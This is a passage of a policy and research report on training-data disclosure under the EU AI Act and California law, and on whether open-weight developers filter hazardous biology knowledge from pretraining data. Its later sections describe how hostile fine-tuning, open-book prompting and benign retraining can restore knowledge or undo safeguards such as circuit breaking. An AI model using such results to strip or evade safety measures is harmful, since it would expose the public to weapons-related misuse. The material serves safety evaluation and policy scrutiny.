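A match would settle the question for that paper. Finding no match would be weaker evidence, because even without a filter, the crawl may have missed the paper or PDF text extraction may have garbled it. Someone writing up AI2 or BigScience should record the data grade with its model version and date, and enter hazard filtering separately as "not graded".

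## Reading the training data summaries that laws require

Transparency scores and openness ratings depend mostly on what developers choose to disclose, but the EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model (roughly what the Index calls a foundation model) on the EU market to publish a summary of its training data. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025. A year later, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, gained the power to enforce it.

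The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Later amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but the enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

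### The template, field by field

Developers have to use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning.

| Field | What the developer must disclose | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Overall data | Size within a broad range, kinds of content, languages, latest collection date | Exact size; proportions of the mix |
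| Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset; a general description of the rest | Names of smaller datasets |
| Licensed data | Whether it has licences, and for text, images or other types | Names of suppliers |
| Other private datasets | Names, if publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names that are not public |
| Web crawling | Crawler names, behaviour and dates; kinds of site; the top 10 percent of domains by volume | Individual pages; the remaining domains |
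| User data | Whether it trained on user data, and from which products | Amounts |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market; information about any others | Amounts |
| Other sources | A description of anything else, such as scanned books or commissioned labelling | Amounts |
| Processing | How it respects copyright opt-outs; how it removes illegal content | Details of internal practices; how it selects data to improve the model |

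The size ranges are very wide. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one developer in it could have 10,000 times as much data as another.

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 percent of all the public data of its type that the developer used. For a developer with 5 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 150 billion tokens. That is 3,000 times the size of the 50 million tokens of virology papers in the earlier example, so the developer would not need to name them.

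The list of crawled domains could be more useful, because a reader could check it for scientific publishers and preprint servers. Small and medium-sized companies can list only the top 5 percent of domains or the top 1,000, whichever is lower. But *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, Trinity College Dublin, August 2026) reported that no developer had named the websites it crawled.

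The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether particular works, such as the influenza paper, were in the training data.

### Does "illegal content" include weapons knowledge?

Only one field in the template concerns the removal of unwanted material. There, developers describe in general terms how they avoid or remove content that is illegal under EU law, for example with blocklists, keywords or classifiers. The European Commission mentions child sexual abuse material, terrorist content, and the unauthorised use of protected works. It calls removal measures "advisable" where such content is likely, so the template itself doesn't require filtering.

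Of these, terrorist content is the only one that might include weapons knowledge. The template doesn't define the term, but the EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content online does. Its definition includes instructions for making weapons or hazardous substances for the purpose of committing terrorist offences, and exempts material published for research or education. If the AI Office reads the term the same way, the field covers a bomb-making manual from an extremist group but not a virology paper legally published in a scientific journal.

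A developer that removed thousands of such papers could mention this in an optional box for other information about processing, but developers could honestly complete every compulsory field without removing any.

### Open-source models and older models

The Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but not from the duty to publish a training data summary. Meta, Mistral and IBM must therefore publish one even when they release a model's weights.

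Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. If a developer can't recover information despite its best efforts, or only with disproportionate burden, it can omit that information if it explains why. The 2025 Index scored flagship models as of May 2025, so the 2027 deadline applies to any of them on the EU market. A developer can therefore comply with the law for now without publishing a summary for its scored model.

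Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warns that developers might present new models as updates of old ones to gain the extra time. The rules for modified models leave a related gap. When a developer builds several versions on one of its existing models, each version's summary may need to cover only the additional training data, with a link to the original model's summary. If the original dates from before August 2025, that summary may not exist yet.

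### California's law and the EU's Code of Practice

California passed AB 2013 in 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 and offered to Californians, so it reaches further back than the EU duty. It has no exemption for open-source models. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners and whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information.

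AB 2013 matches the Index's processing indicators more closely than the EU template does, because it requires developers to disclose whether they cleaned, processed or modified their data, and why. Developers could meet that requirement by reporting that they deleted duplicates to improve quality. The law has no item on dangerous knowledge or illegal content.

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories fill in a longer form on how they obtained and processed their data, including any measures to detect unsuitable sources. The form is for regulators and, in part, for businesses that build on the model, so someone scoring public disclosures usually won't see it. Signing is also weak evidence of openness about data. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher on the 2025 Index, but mostly because they disclosed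 more about how people use their models.

### How researchers have graded the summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) turns the template into 242 checks, 17 of which concern data processing. An evaluator marks each check 0, 0.5 or 1, and more important checks carry more weight. A transparency score reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. A usefulness score reflects whether people can find the summary, understand it and act on it.

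In January 2026 the researchers looked first for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. They eventually scored five documents.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
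| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

It isn't clear that Microsoft meant the Phi-4 document as a summary under the Act. Blankvoort and colleagues included it because its structure resembled the template. Where the template has a question about public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

A developer can get a high percentage without disclosing much. Bria AI got full marks in most sections, but it trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires very little. The "correctness" checks are also limited, because the evaluators had the documents but not the training data.

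The scoring was also less independent than the Index's. One evaluator marked each summary and the other verified the marks, and they recorded no disagreements. The totals don't quite follow the published method either. The paper describes the overall score as an average of the section scores, but for Apertus that average is 95.2 percent for transparency, not the reported 92.9. Dick Blankvoort also works on the European Open Source AI Index, so a developer's high scores on both don't come from two unconnected sets of raters.

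The team has kept grading summaries since then. By 7 August 2026 it had found 39, which typically earned a C for transparency and a C- to D for usefulness. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80 summaries found and 46 apparently missing. Of the 64 graded so far, six have an A or A+ for transparency, all from European developers: Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Aleph Alpha.

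A summary that seems to be missing may just be hard to find, because there is no official register. The researchers came across some of the big companies' summaries almost by accident.

### What six developers have published

| Developer | Models with a graded summary | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3, Mistral Small 4, three Ministral 3 models | C | C |
| Meta | Muse Spark, Muse Image, Muse Glimmer | C | D+ |
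| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| IBM | None; four Granite models listed as missing | – | – |
| Alibaba | Not in the Lab's lists | – | – |
| AI2 | Not in the Lab's lists | – | – |

The AI Accountability Lab couldn't find a summary for IBM's Granite 4.0 H, 4.1, 4.1 Vision or 4.2, which is surprising because IBM scored 95 on the Index. It also couldn't find summaries for two models from Writer, another of the Index's top three. IBM may already have published most of the same information elsewhere, since it answered the Index's data questions in full for Granite 3.3, but a technical paper in a different format doesn't satisfy the Act.

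The Lab has neither found a summary from Alibaba or AI2 nor listed one as missing, so its lists don't show whether either developer has published one. In any case, AI2's downloadable datasets are far more informative than a completed template would be.

#### Mistral

Mistral AI keeps its training datasets private, but its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for Ministral 3 8B, an open-weight model, lists Common Crawl as one of the public datasets it used. The company also names two of its own models as sources of synthetic data and confirms that it trained on user data. It entered "NA" for the names of its crawlers.

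Mistral says it removes illegal content in two stages. At collection, it relies on public datasets whose makers exclude "illegal and harmful content" through blocklists, automatic classification and robots.txt. Robots.txt is an odd inclusion, because website owners use this file to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone, not to identify illegal material. During processing, Mistral applies "proprietary filters, deduplication, and safety classifiers".

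Of Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek, Mistral comes closest to mentioning a hazard filter, with the term "safety classifiers". It doesn't define the term, which appears in an answer about illegal content and could easily mean a filter for abuse imagery. Mistral also reports that the sites it crawled most included academic and technical repositories, where a crawler would find the influenza paper.

#### Meta

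Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Muse Spark, which isn't a Llama model, so it can't be used to update Llama 4's score. Under illegal content, Meta mentions "cleaning, filtering, summarization and ratings" and "proactive measures aimed at preventing the inclusion of illegal content". Meta doesn't describe the measures or name any type of content that it removes.

Other answers give just as little detail. The template requires the names of large public datasets, but Meta gives much the same general description as it did for Llama 4. It lists the size of its text, its images and video, and its audio as "More than 10 trillions tokens" each, although the template measures audio in hours.

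The AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026) gives the data processing section of Meta's summary 66 percent for transparency, compared with 54 percent for the summary overall. Meta's answers in that section scored 0 for clarity but 100 for consistency and correctness. An evaluator can find little to mark as wrong in a vague answer, so the section's wording is a better guide to filtering than its percentage.

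#### DeepSeek

DeepSeek (2026) published technical documentation for V4, though this may not be the document that the Lab graded. DeepSeek writes that it uses "technical methods to acquire and filter" public data and removes personal information where it can. The document doesn't mention illegal content or repeat the list of harmful content that the Index's scorers quoted for DeepSeek-R1, so it is less informative about filtering than the older account.

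### Will the summaries raise Index scores?

Wan and colleagues designed the 2025 indicators to align with the EU template, and they expect companies' data scores to rise as the law takes effect. Until a new edition comes out, scoring the published summaries against the 2025 criteria is the closest thing to a test of that prediction.

Mistral's score would probably rise. A scorer could reasonably give Ministral 3 8B one point for the methods of acquiring data and one for the sources of synthetic data. A scorer as generous as the Index team was to DeepSeek could fairly add two more, for the methods and purpose of processing, which would take Mistral from 0 to 4 of the 20 points for data.

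Meta might lose the point it earned for giving the size of Llama 4's training data, because for Muse Spark it has only ticked the top size range, and the Index has required an actual figure. DeepSeek would gain little from its V4 documentation, which repeats wording about public and licensed data that had already earned 0 for acquisition methods, according to Stanford CRFM.

The template also limits how far scores can rise, because a developer could fill it in perfectly and still miss the Index's points for naming its licensed sources, breaking down its data by subject and giving outsiders access. Few developers are near that limit, since nine of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index now have at least one graded summary and none has a transparency grade above C+.

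The forecast therefore looks right for companies that used to disclose almost nothing, but each will likely gain only a few points. Stricter enforcement could increase that gain, especially if the AI Office makes developers list the domains they crawled. Anyone updating a score from a summary should enter a size range as a range, and record an answer about illegal content under harmful-content filtering unless the developer says it removes dangerous knowledge.

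## What evidence would show that hazardous data was removed

A developer can earn full marks from the Index and the openness raters, and complete every compulsory field of the EU's template, without disclosing whether it removed papers on making viruses more transmissible. To show that it removed them, the developer needs several kinds of evidence.

### From disclosure to assurance

The statement "We filtered our data" is a disclosure. Assurance requires evidence, which an outsider can rely on, that the developer applied the filter and that it works. The table divides the gap between disclosure and assurance into seven claims.

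| Claim | What would support it | Index data points | Openness grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer filtered its data | A public statement | Yes | Sometimes |
| It describes the filter | A list of steps, tools and thresholds | Yes, without thresholds | Sometimes |
| The filter targets hazardous knowledge | Named topics, such as enhancing pathogens | No, though the written answer might | No |
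| Outsiders can inspect the data | A download, or access for an auditor | Partly, since access for one outside party is enough | Yes, for a top data grade |
| Someone has measured what the filter missed | Expert review of documents the filter kept | No | No |
| The trained model lacks the knowledge | Tests against an unfiltered twin | No | No |
| It still lacks the knowledge after fine-tuning | Attacks of a stated length, with stated data | No | No |

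A later claim can be true of a developer even when the earlier ones are not. AI2 lets anyone inspect its data but does not claim to have removed hazards from it, and a very small model may lack virology knowledge simply because it is small.

Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that, for its open-weight model gpt-oss, it "filtered the data for harmful content in pre-training, especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". This is more explicit than the answers from any of the six developers in the Index discussed above, but it doesn't include a figure for how much OpenAI removed or missed. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the big companies could certainly filter this way, "and who knows if they do it".

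Developers of biological models have been more precise. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the makers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. An outsider with the data could check that by looking for those genomes. Ordinary text is much harder to divide so clearly into what should be removed and what can stay.

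### A perfect data score with no hazard filter

Suppose a company called Larkmoor releases a model trained on 2 trillion tokens. Larkmoor removed duplicates, pages that weren't in English and badly written pages from the training data. It explains why it took each step and names the software it used, which earns all three processing points.

Larkmoor also names its crawler, datasets and suppliers, breaks down its data by language and subject, and lets an outside auditor examine it. It truthfully reports that it used no customer data and hired no one to write text. Once it fills in the remaining details, it scores 20 out of 20 for data. But nobody at Larkmoor has thought about bioweapons. 3,000 virology papers passed all three steps because they are original, in English and well written.

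A second hypothetical developer removes those papers, has biologists check the result, and publishes a full account of the filter, but keeps its crawler, suppliers and data mix secret. It might score 3 out of 20.

### What happens to a model when the text is gone

O'Brien and colleagues provide the most complete public evidence, because they trained and released models that are identical except for whether their training data went through a hazard filter. Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, the first 500 billion from the web and the last 50 billion from a mix with more scientific papers and instructions.

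To build the filter, the researchers had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on dual-use biology, which produced a blocklist of 6,178 terms. The strong filter discards any document that contains at least two of them. A less strict version passes those documents to a classifier, a small model trained to tell hazardous papers from ordinary biology, and discards only the ones the classifier flags. The version that used the most computing added less than 1 percent to the amount needed for training.

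The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. One version offered four answers and left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the other version, the researchers hid the options from the model and checked which one it gave the highest probability. Guessing would score 25 percent on both.

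| | No filter | Strong filter | Gentler filter in the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web documents removed | 0% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Last-stage documents removed | 0% | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| Hazard questions, options shown | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| Hazard questions, options hidden | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.88% |

The strongly filtered model did no better than guessing when the answer options were hidden, and its general ability barely changed. When the options were shown, it kept more than half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. Some of that lead may reflect skill at multiple-choice tests, but a developer that reported only the hidden-option result would make its filter look better than if it reported both.

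Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that filtering lowered a model's score on hazard questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with no significant drop on ordinary tests. They describe this as a 33 percent reduction, because they measure it from the 25 percent that guessing would score:

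(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

By the same formula, O'Brien's strong filter gave a 42 percent reduction with the options shown. The comparison is rough, because the models and questions differ. Anthropic's unfiltered model also scored less than 9 points above chance, so it had little hazardous knowledge to remove. Chen and colleagues call the model medium-sized but don't report its number of parameters or the share of the data they removed.

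Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on documents that a language model had written for the purpose. The best one scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms, but it failed when they added it as a second step after the classifier they eventually chose. The resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic ones. A developer that reports an accuracy of 96 percent should therefore also say what it tested the filter on.

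*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that filtering may become more effective as models grow. It removes individual tokens from the training data, because unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents. This reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models. The largest had only 1.8 billion parameters, though, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence about an open-weight model hundreds of times that size.

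### How many hazardous documents get through

The number of hazardous documents left in a filtered dataset depends on the size of the dataset, the share of it that was hazardous, and the filter's recall, which is the proportion of hazardous documents it catches:

documents left = total documents × hazardous share × (1 − recall)

O'Brien's web dataset had 409,935,485 documents, and the blocklist caught 98.02 percent of the hazardous papers in a test set, so it missed 1.98 percent. Nobody knows the hazardous share. If it was one in a thousand, the dataset had about 410,000 hazardous documents, and the filter left:

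409,935,485 × 0.001 × 0.0198 ≈ 8,100

| Assumed hazardous share | Hazardous documents before filtering | Left after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 41,000 | 810 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 410,000 | 8,100 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.1 million | 81,000 |

Which row applies depends on what counts as hazardous. When the researchers set their classifier to remove only documents it rated more likely hazardous than not, it removed 0.94 percent of the web data, close to the bottom row. But their target was a broad stand-in for dangerous biology. *BioTIER* (2026), which describes a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, says that only a tiny fraction of tens of millions of biomedical articles is truly high-risk. It also warns that strong safeguards are hard to build without a clear definition of "hazardous".

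Recall on the open web is probably lower than 98.02 percent, because the test papers came from the same collection as the papers that supplied the blocklist terms. If recall on lecture notes, forum posts and news stories was 90 percent, the figure in the middle row would rise from 8,100 to 41,000.

O'Brien and colleagues also report a recall of 98.21 percent on a second test set, which adds 1,027 hazardous web pages. The researchers drew these pages from those the blocklist had already flagged, so the blocklist was bound to catch every one. (Catching 98.02 percent of the papers and all 1,027 web pages gives 98.21 percent overall.) The second test therefore can't confirm the first result or show what the blocklist missed on the web.

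To find out whether the filter removed the hazardous data, someone would have to examine the roughly 375 million documents it kept. If biologists read 10,000 of these at random and found nothing hazardous, the usual 95 percent upper limit on the hazardous share would be 3 in 10,000, which still allows for about 113,000 hazardous documents. A targeted search for known papers or rare technical terms would be more informative than a random sample of that size.

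The opposite error, removing harmless documents, is easier to measure. On the second test set, only 44 percent of the documents the blocklist flagged were hazardous, so most of what it would have removed was harmless. A developer that reports removing 8 percent of its data may have removed a lot of ordinary biology text.

A few thousand missed documents may not matter, since the strongly filtered model scored no better than chance with the options hidden, despite any hazardous documents the blocklist let through. A miss rate and a test of the finished model are therefore stronger evidence together than either is alone.

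### Fine-tuning and text in the prompt

O'Brien's filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 305 million tokens from papers on dual-use biology. The fine-tuning took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't much fine-tuning in absolute terms, and that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands.

They expect suitable text to be scarce. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous documents might be harder to assemble. It is unknown how good that collection would have to be.

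Harmless fine-tuning could also weaken safeguards, and businesses routinely fine-tune open-weight models on their own data. Training on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' hazard scores unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard applied after pretraining that disrupts how a model processes hazardous text.

*No Safe Dose* (2026) found that image generators still produced unsafe pictures when trained only on images that a filter had labelled safe, apparently by combining harmless elements. Further training on safe images made them produce more unsafe pictures. These results fit the idea that filters work better against precise facts than against general tendencies. They are also a reason to test the version of a model that people download.

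Filtering is weakest when the user supplies the missing text. For an open-book test, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but combining fine-tuning with the open-book test defeated every defence they tried. They point out that a person who can find the right document may not gain much from having a model read it. That point applies less to a model that can explain the document and troubleshoot the experiment.

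Kyle O'Brien, the study's joint first author, has since written that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe, and that companies may be treating it as a robust solution. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models become more capable.

Developers can combine filtering with other measures during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered data while repeatedly adjusting them to be worse at predicting the unwanted text. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens to restore the missing knowledge as with filtering alone. That knowledge was general medicine, so the method has not yet been shown to work on weapons knowledge.

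However, slow relearning doesn't prove that a developer removed the data. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes small experiments in which rescaling some of a model's weights left its output unchanged but changed how quickly fine-tuning worked. A developer claiming tamper resistance should therefore report results from several kinds of attack, with the number of steps and the data used in each.

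### Is inspectable data enough?

Open data lets outsiders search for hazardous documents without the developer's permission, and search again years later if a seemingly harmless line of research turns out to be dangerous. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025), which presents a tool for searching whole web datasets, argues that analysing the training data is the main defence for open models, since no one can control them after release.

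Outsiders do check training corpora for specific material. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) reports a search of the full OLMo 2 training corpus for questions from MATH-500, a mathematics test. Of the 219 questions long enough for the strictest version of the search, 77 shared a 25-word passage with the corpus.

The same openness has let researchers find harmful content in published data. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, searched Dolma, an open dataset behind AI2's OLMo models, and concluded that it probably contains hundreds of thousands of documents with extremist content or hate speech, including direct calls for violence. Dolma would have deserved the same grade for access with or without these documents. They are a matter for harmful-content filtering, but the same reasoning applies to virology papers.

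The closest thing to a public hazard check is a search of the training data for Apertus, the Swiss model. In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) indexed 8.6 trillion of the model's 15.2 trillion training tokens and searched them for 17 chemicals linked to weapons or explosives. They found 2.96 million English documents that mention at least one. Most of the hits were for common substances such as glycerine and nitric acid, usually in contexts unrelated to weapons.

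At a minute per document, one person would need about 25 years of full-time work to read everything that Altemir Mariñas and colleagues found in their search. They counted the documents but didn't try to classify them, so the search identifies documents to check without establishing what they contain. They also found many hits for rare weapons-related terms in languages other than English, which an English blocklist could easily miss.

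Their work weakens the excuse that checking is too expensive, because building the index took less than 0.1 percent of the computing used to train the model. The expert judgement that comes afterwards is the expensive part, and no openness rating gives developers credit for paying for it.

Open training data lets outsiders check whether hazardous material was removed, but it doesn't show that anyone has checked. Someone assessing a fully open model should look for a specific, identified search, the version of the data it covered, and its result. Until these are available, the assessor can fairly record the data as "inspectable, not known to be checked."

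### Does disclosure help attackers?

O'Brien and colleagues published their models, their filtering code and a sample of 100 blocklist terms, but out of caution they withheld the documents their filter removed. Withholding them seems right, especially if selecting the papers is the part of an attack that takes the most work.

The same argument applies, less strongly, to the filter itself. Someone could run a published hazard classifier over a public web crawl and keep whatever it flags. O'Brien's blocklist would also flag a lot of ordinary biology, but a more accurate classifier would make a better search tool, so a developer has a reasonable case for keeping one private.

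An attacker could compare a published filtered dataset with the original crawl to see what was removed, but would have difficulty telling which documents the hazard filter removed, because quality filters and deduplication usually remove far more. Olmo 3's data processing removed about 79 of every 80 web documents without using a hazard filter.

Developers should still report their results. They can publish the model's test scores and the estimated share of hazardous documents their filter missed without revealing which documents are hazardous. For the sensitive parts, they could let independent biologists examine the classifier and a sample of the documents it let through, then publish their findings.

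### What safety scorecards ask

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators, and none of the indicator definitions mentions filtering training data. A question about hazard filtering would fit more naturally in a safety scorecard like this one than in a transparency index.

The closest is "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning", which covers whether people can remove a model's safety measures by training it further. The entries for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek V4, Mistral Large 3, and the open models from Alibaba and Z.ai all read "No tamper-resistant safeguards". Given O'Brien's results, a hazard filter would arguably count as a tamper-resistant safeguard. But the entry for OpenAI's gpt-oss doesn't mention the filter that OpenAI says it used, which suggests the people gathering evidence weren't looking for one.

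That indicator has no separate grade. An expert panel reads the evidence and grades each company on six broad domains, with no fixed weights for the indicators. Mistral's F for "Current Harms" therefore also reflects benchmark results, privacy, military work and other matters. Overall, Meta received a D+, Alibaba and Z.ai a D−, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F. IBM, AI2 and BigScience aren't included.

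One of the benchmarks measures whether a model refuses dangerous virology questions. DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Large 3 both scored 100, the worst possible result. But a model may refuse questions it knows how to answer, or answer them incorrectly, so the scores provide little evidence about the training data.

In its company survey, the institute asked developers whether they had fine-tuned their latest model on dangerous tasks before release, to see how capable an attacker could make it. OpenAI answered that it hadn't done so for GPT-5.5, whose weights are private, but had done so for gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity, and had published the results. For an open-weight model, this kind of test is better evidence than a statement about filtering, because it examines what someone could do with the downloaded weights.

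Mistral told Axios that the scorecard penalises open-source efforts, and that "open, independently scrutinized models" are a check on the power of a few companies (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The criticism is fair for the fine-tuning indicator, on which developers can easily do well by keeping their weights private. Mistral keeps its training data private, though, so outsiders can scrutinise what its models do but not what it filtered out of the data.

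A company could still mention hazard filtering in its safety framework, and the panel could credit it under "Risk Treatment", which covers measures to reduce risk. That credit would depend on the company's own account, because the Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

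## Judging six open-weight releases

Of the developers of six prominent open-weight releases, only OpenAI clearly states that it filtered weapons-related knowledge out of its model's training data. That model, gpt-oss, has never received an Index score. IBM's Granite 3.3 has the highest Index score on record, but IBM has made no such statement about it.

The other four releases are BigScience's BLOOM (with its fine-tuned version, BLOOMZ), Meta's Llama 4, AI2's Olmo 3 and Mistral Large 4. The same five questions apply to all six releases. If there is a transparency score, which model was scored? Can outsiders download the training data? What does the developer say it filtered, and how? Does the developer say the filtering targeted biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber hazards? Has anyone outside the developer tested the result?

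### BLOOM and BLOOMZ

BigScience released BLOOM in 2022 and then fine-tuned it to follow instructions, producing BLOOMZ. The 2023 Index score of 53 is for BLOOMZ. But a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, so anyone checking for virology papers has to look at BLOOM's data.

That data is a collection called ROOTS, which holds 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. BigScience released a large part of it, so outsiders can search much of the training text. The project also published the fine-tuning data for BLOOMZ.

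BigScience filtered the web pages in ROOTS for quality, using signs such as repeated text, and applied word lists that seem aimed mainly at pornography. This kind of filtering was enough to earn BLOOMZ the harmful-data point in 2023, but it would not have removed the influenza paper. BigScience doesn't appear to have said it would remove material on weapons or cyberattacks, which is unsurprising because few developers were discussing the idea when the project finished. No one seems to have published a search of ROOTS for hazardous material, although the data would allow one.

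### Llama 4

The Index's score of 31 is for Llama 4, a name that covers more than one model. In the answers that Stanford CRFM published, Meta gives about 40 trillion training tokens for Llama 4 Scout and about 22 trillion for Llama 4 Maverick. The scorers cite only the 22 trillion figure in their justification. A reader who used it for Scout would understate that model's training data by nearly half.

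Outsiders can't download the data. Meta says it limited its collection in one way, by using Facebook and Instagram posts only if their audience is set to Public. This limit protects users' privacy and doesn't apply to scientific papers.

Meta disclosed nothing about data processing, so outsiders don't know what it filtered or whether it targeted hazards. Outside testers can examine only the finished model. If it answers a virology question badly, they can't tell whether Meta removed the relevant papers or the model just learned them poorly.

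### Olmo 3

AI2 describes its filtering most fully for Olmo 3, not for its newer Olmicro models. The Index has no score for either, but anyone can download Olmo 3's training text.

AI2 describes no step aimed at weapons or cyberattacks beyond its blocklist and quality rules. Outsiders have searched its earlier datasets for other material, so searching Olmo 3's data for hazardous biology is feasible, but nobody appears to have published such a search.

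Such a search would probably find hazardous papers, given how much scientific text is in the mix. Of the six releases, Olmo 3 therefore gives outsiders the best chance of getting a firm answer.

### Granite 3.3

IBM's score of 95 is for Granite 3.3, but many of the answers behind it, including those on computing power, energy use and risk tests, describe Granite 3.0.

IBM doesn't distribute the training data, but according to Stanford CRFM, it names its largest public sources, including FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline, two filtered collections of web pages. IBM has also published the recipe for GneissWeb, its own filtered version of Common Crawl, so that others can recreate it. An outsider could therefore rebuild and search a good part of the web text.

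IBM's HAP filter targets only abusive language, as IBM's *Purifying AI* confirms, so it would keep the influenza paper. IBM removes malware in the same step, which is the closest any of its answers comes to describing a cyber filter. IBM explains that classifiers flag the abusive text but doesn't explain how it detects malware. Removing malicious code would still leave most written explanations of how to attack a computer system.

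IBM's list of risks makes a hidden weapons filter look even less likely. The company says it considered explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal information. It doesn't list bioweapons design or cybersecurity, both of which are in the Index's sample answer to the same question. "Harmful information" might include weapons, but IBM says it addresses all seven risks by fine-tuning the model.

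Outside firms have tested Granite models. Robust Intelligence provides an automated tool for provoking bad behaviour, and HiddenLayer tried to provoke it by hand in the version of Granite that handles images. IBM says it would hold back any model that averaged below 0.8 on AttaQ, a public set of hostile questions. The scores it reports, between 0.81 and 0.87 for the seven risks, are for Granite 3.0. These tests measure how a finished model responds to a user, not what the data filters missed.

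### gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes in August 2025. The pretraining section of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers hazard filtering in one sentence. That sentence includes the line about hazardous biosecurity knowledge that Fortune quoted, and adds that OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material.

The sentence doesn't mention cyberattacks, although OpenAI tested the model's hacking ability before release. O'Brien and colleagues include gpt-oss in their finding that developers give no details of such filtering.

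Outsiders can't download the training data to check the filter. OpenAI describes it as a text-only dataset of trillions of tokens, with a focus on science, technology, coding and general knowledge. That focus makes the filter more important, because the scientific literature includes hazardous papers.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) discusses how a developer could use cryptographic records of a training run to prove that it left out certain material, without publishing the data it did use. For a run with trillions of pieces of data, though, this currently takes far too much computation.

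#### How gpt-oss would score

gpt-oss is the only one of the six releases with a stated weapons filter, but judged on the pretraining section of its model card, it would probably score only one or two points out of 20 on the Index's data indicators. "Trillions of tokens" is less precise than the one significant figure that the data-size indicator requires. A generous scorer might award a point for the purpose of the filter, but the methods indicator requires a list of every processing step, and the techniques indicator requires an explanation of how each step works.

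OpenAI's 2025 Index score is for a different model. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the company's entry as o3, whose weights are private. OpenAI scored 35, with no points for disclosing the size of o3's training data or the computing power used to train it.

OpenAI also missed the easiest point on data, for disclosing how it acquired the data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that it used public internet data, data from partners, and information from users and human trainers. Meta got the point for a description that was hardly more specific. The scorers may have had a good reason for this fine distinction, such as Meta's clearer reference to licensed data.

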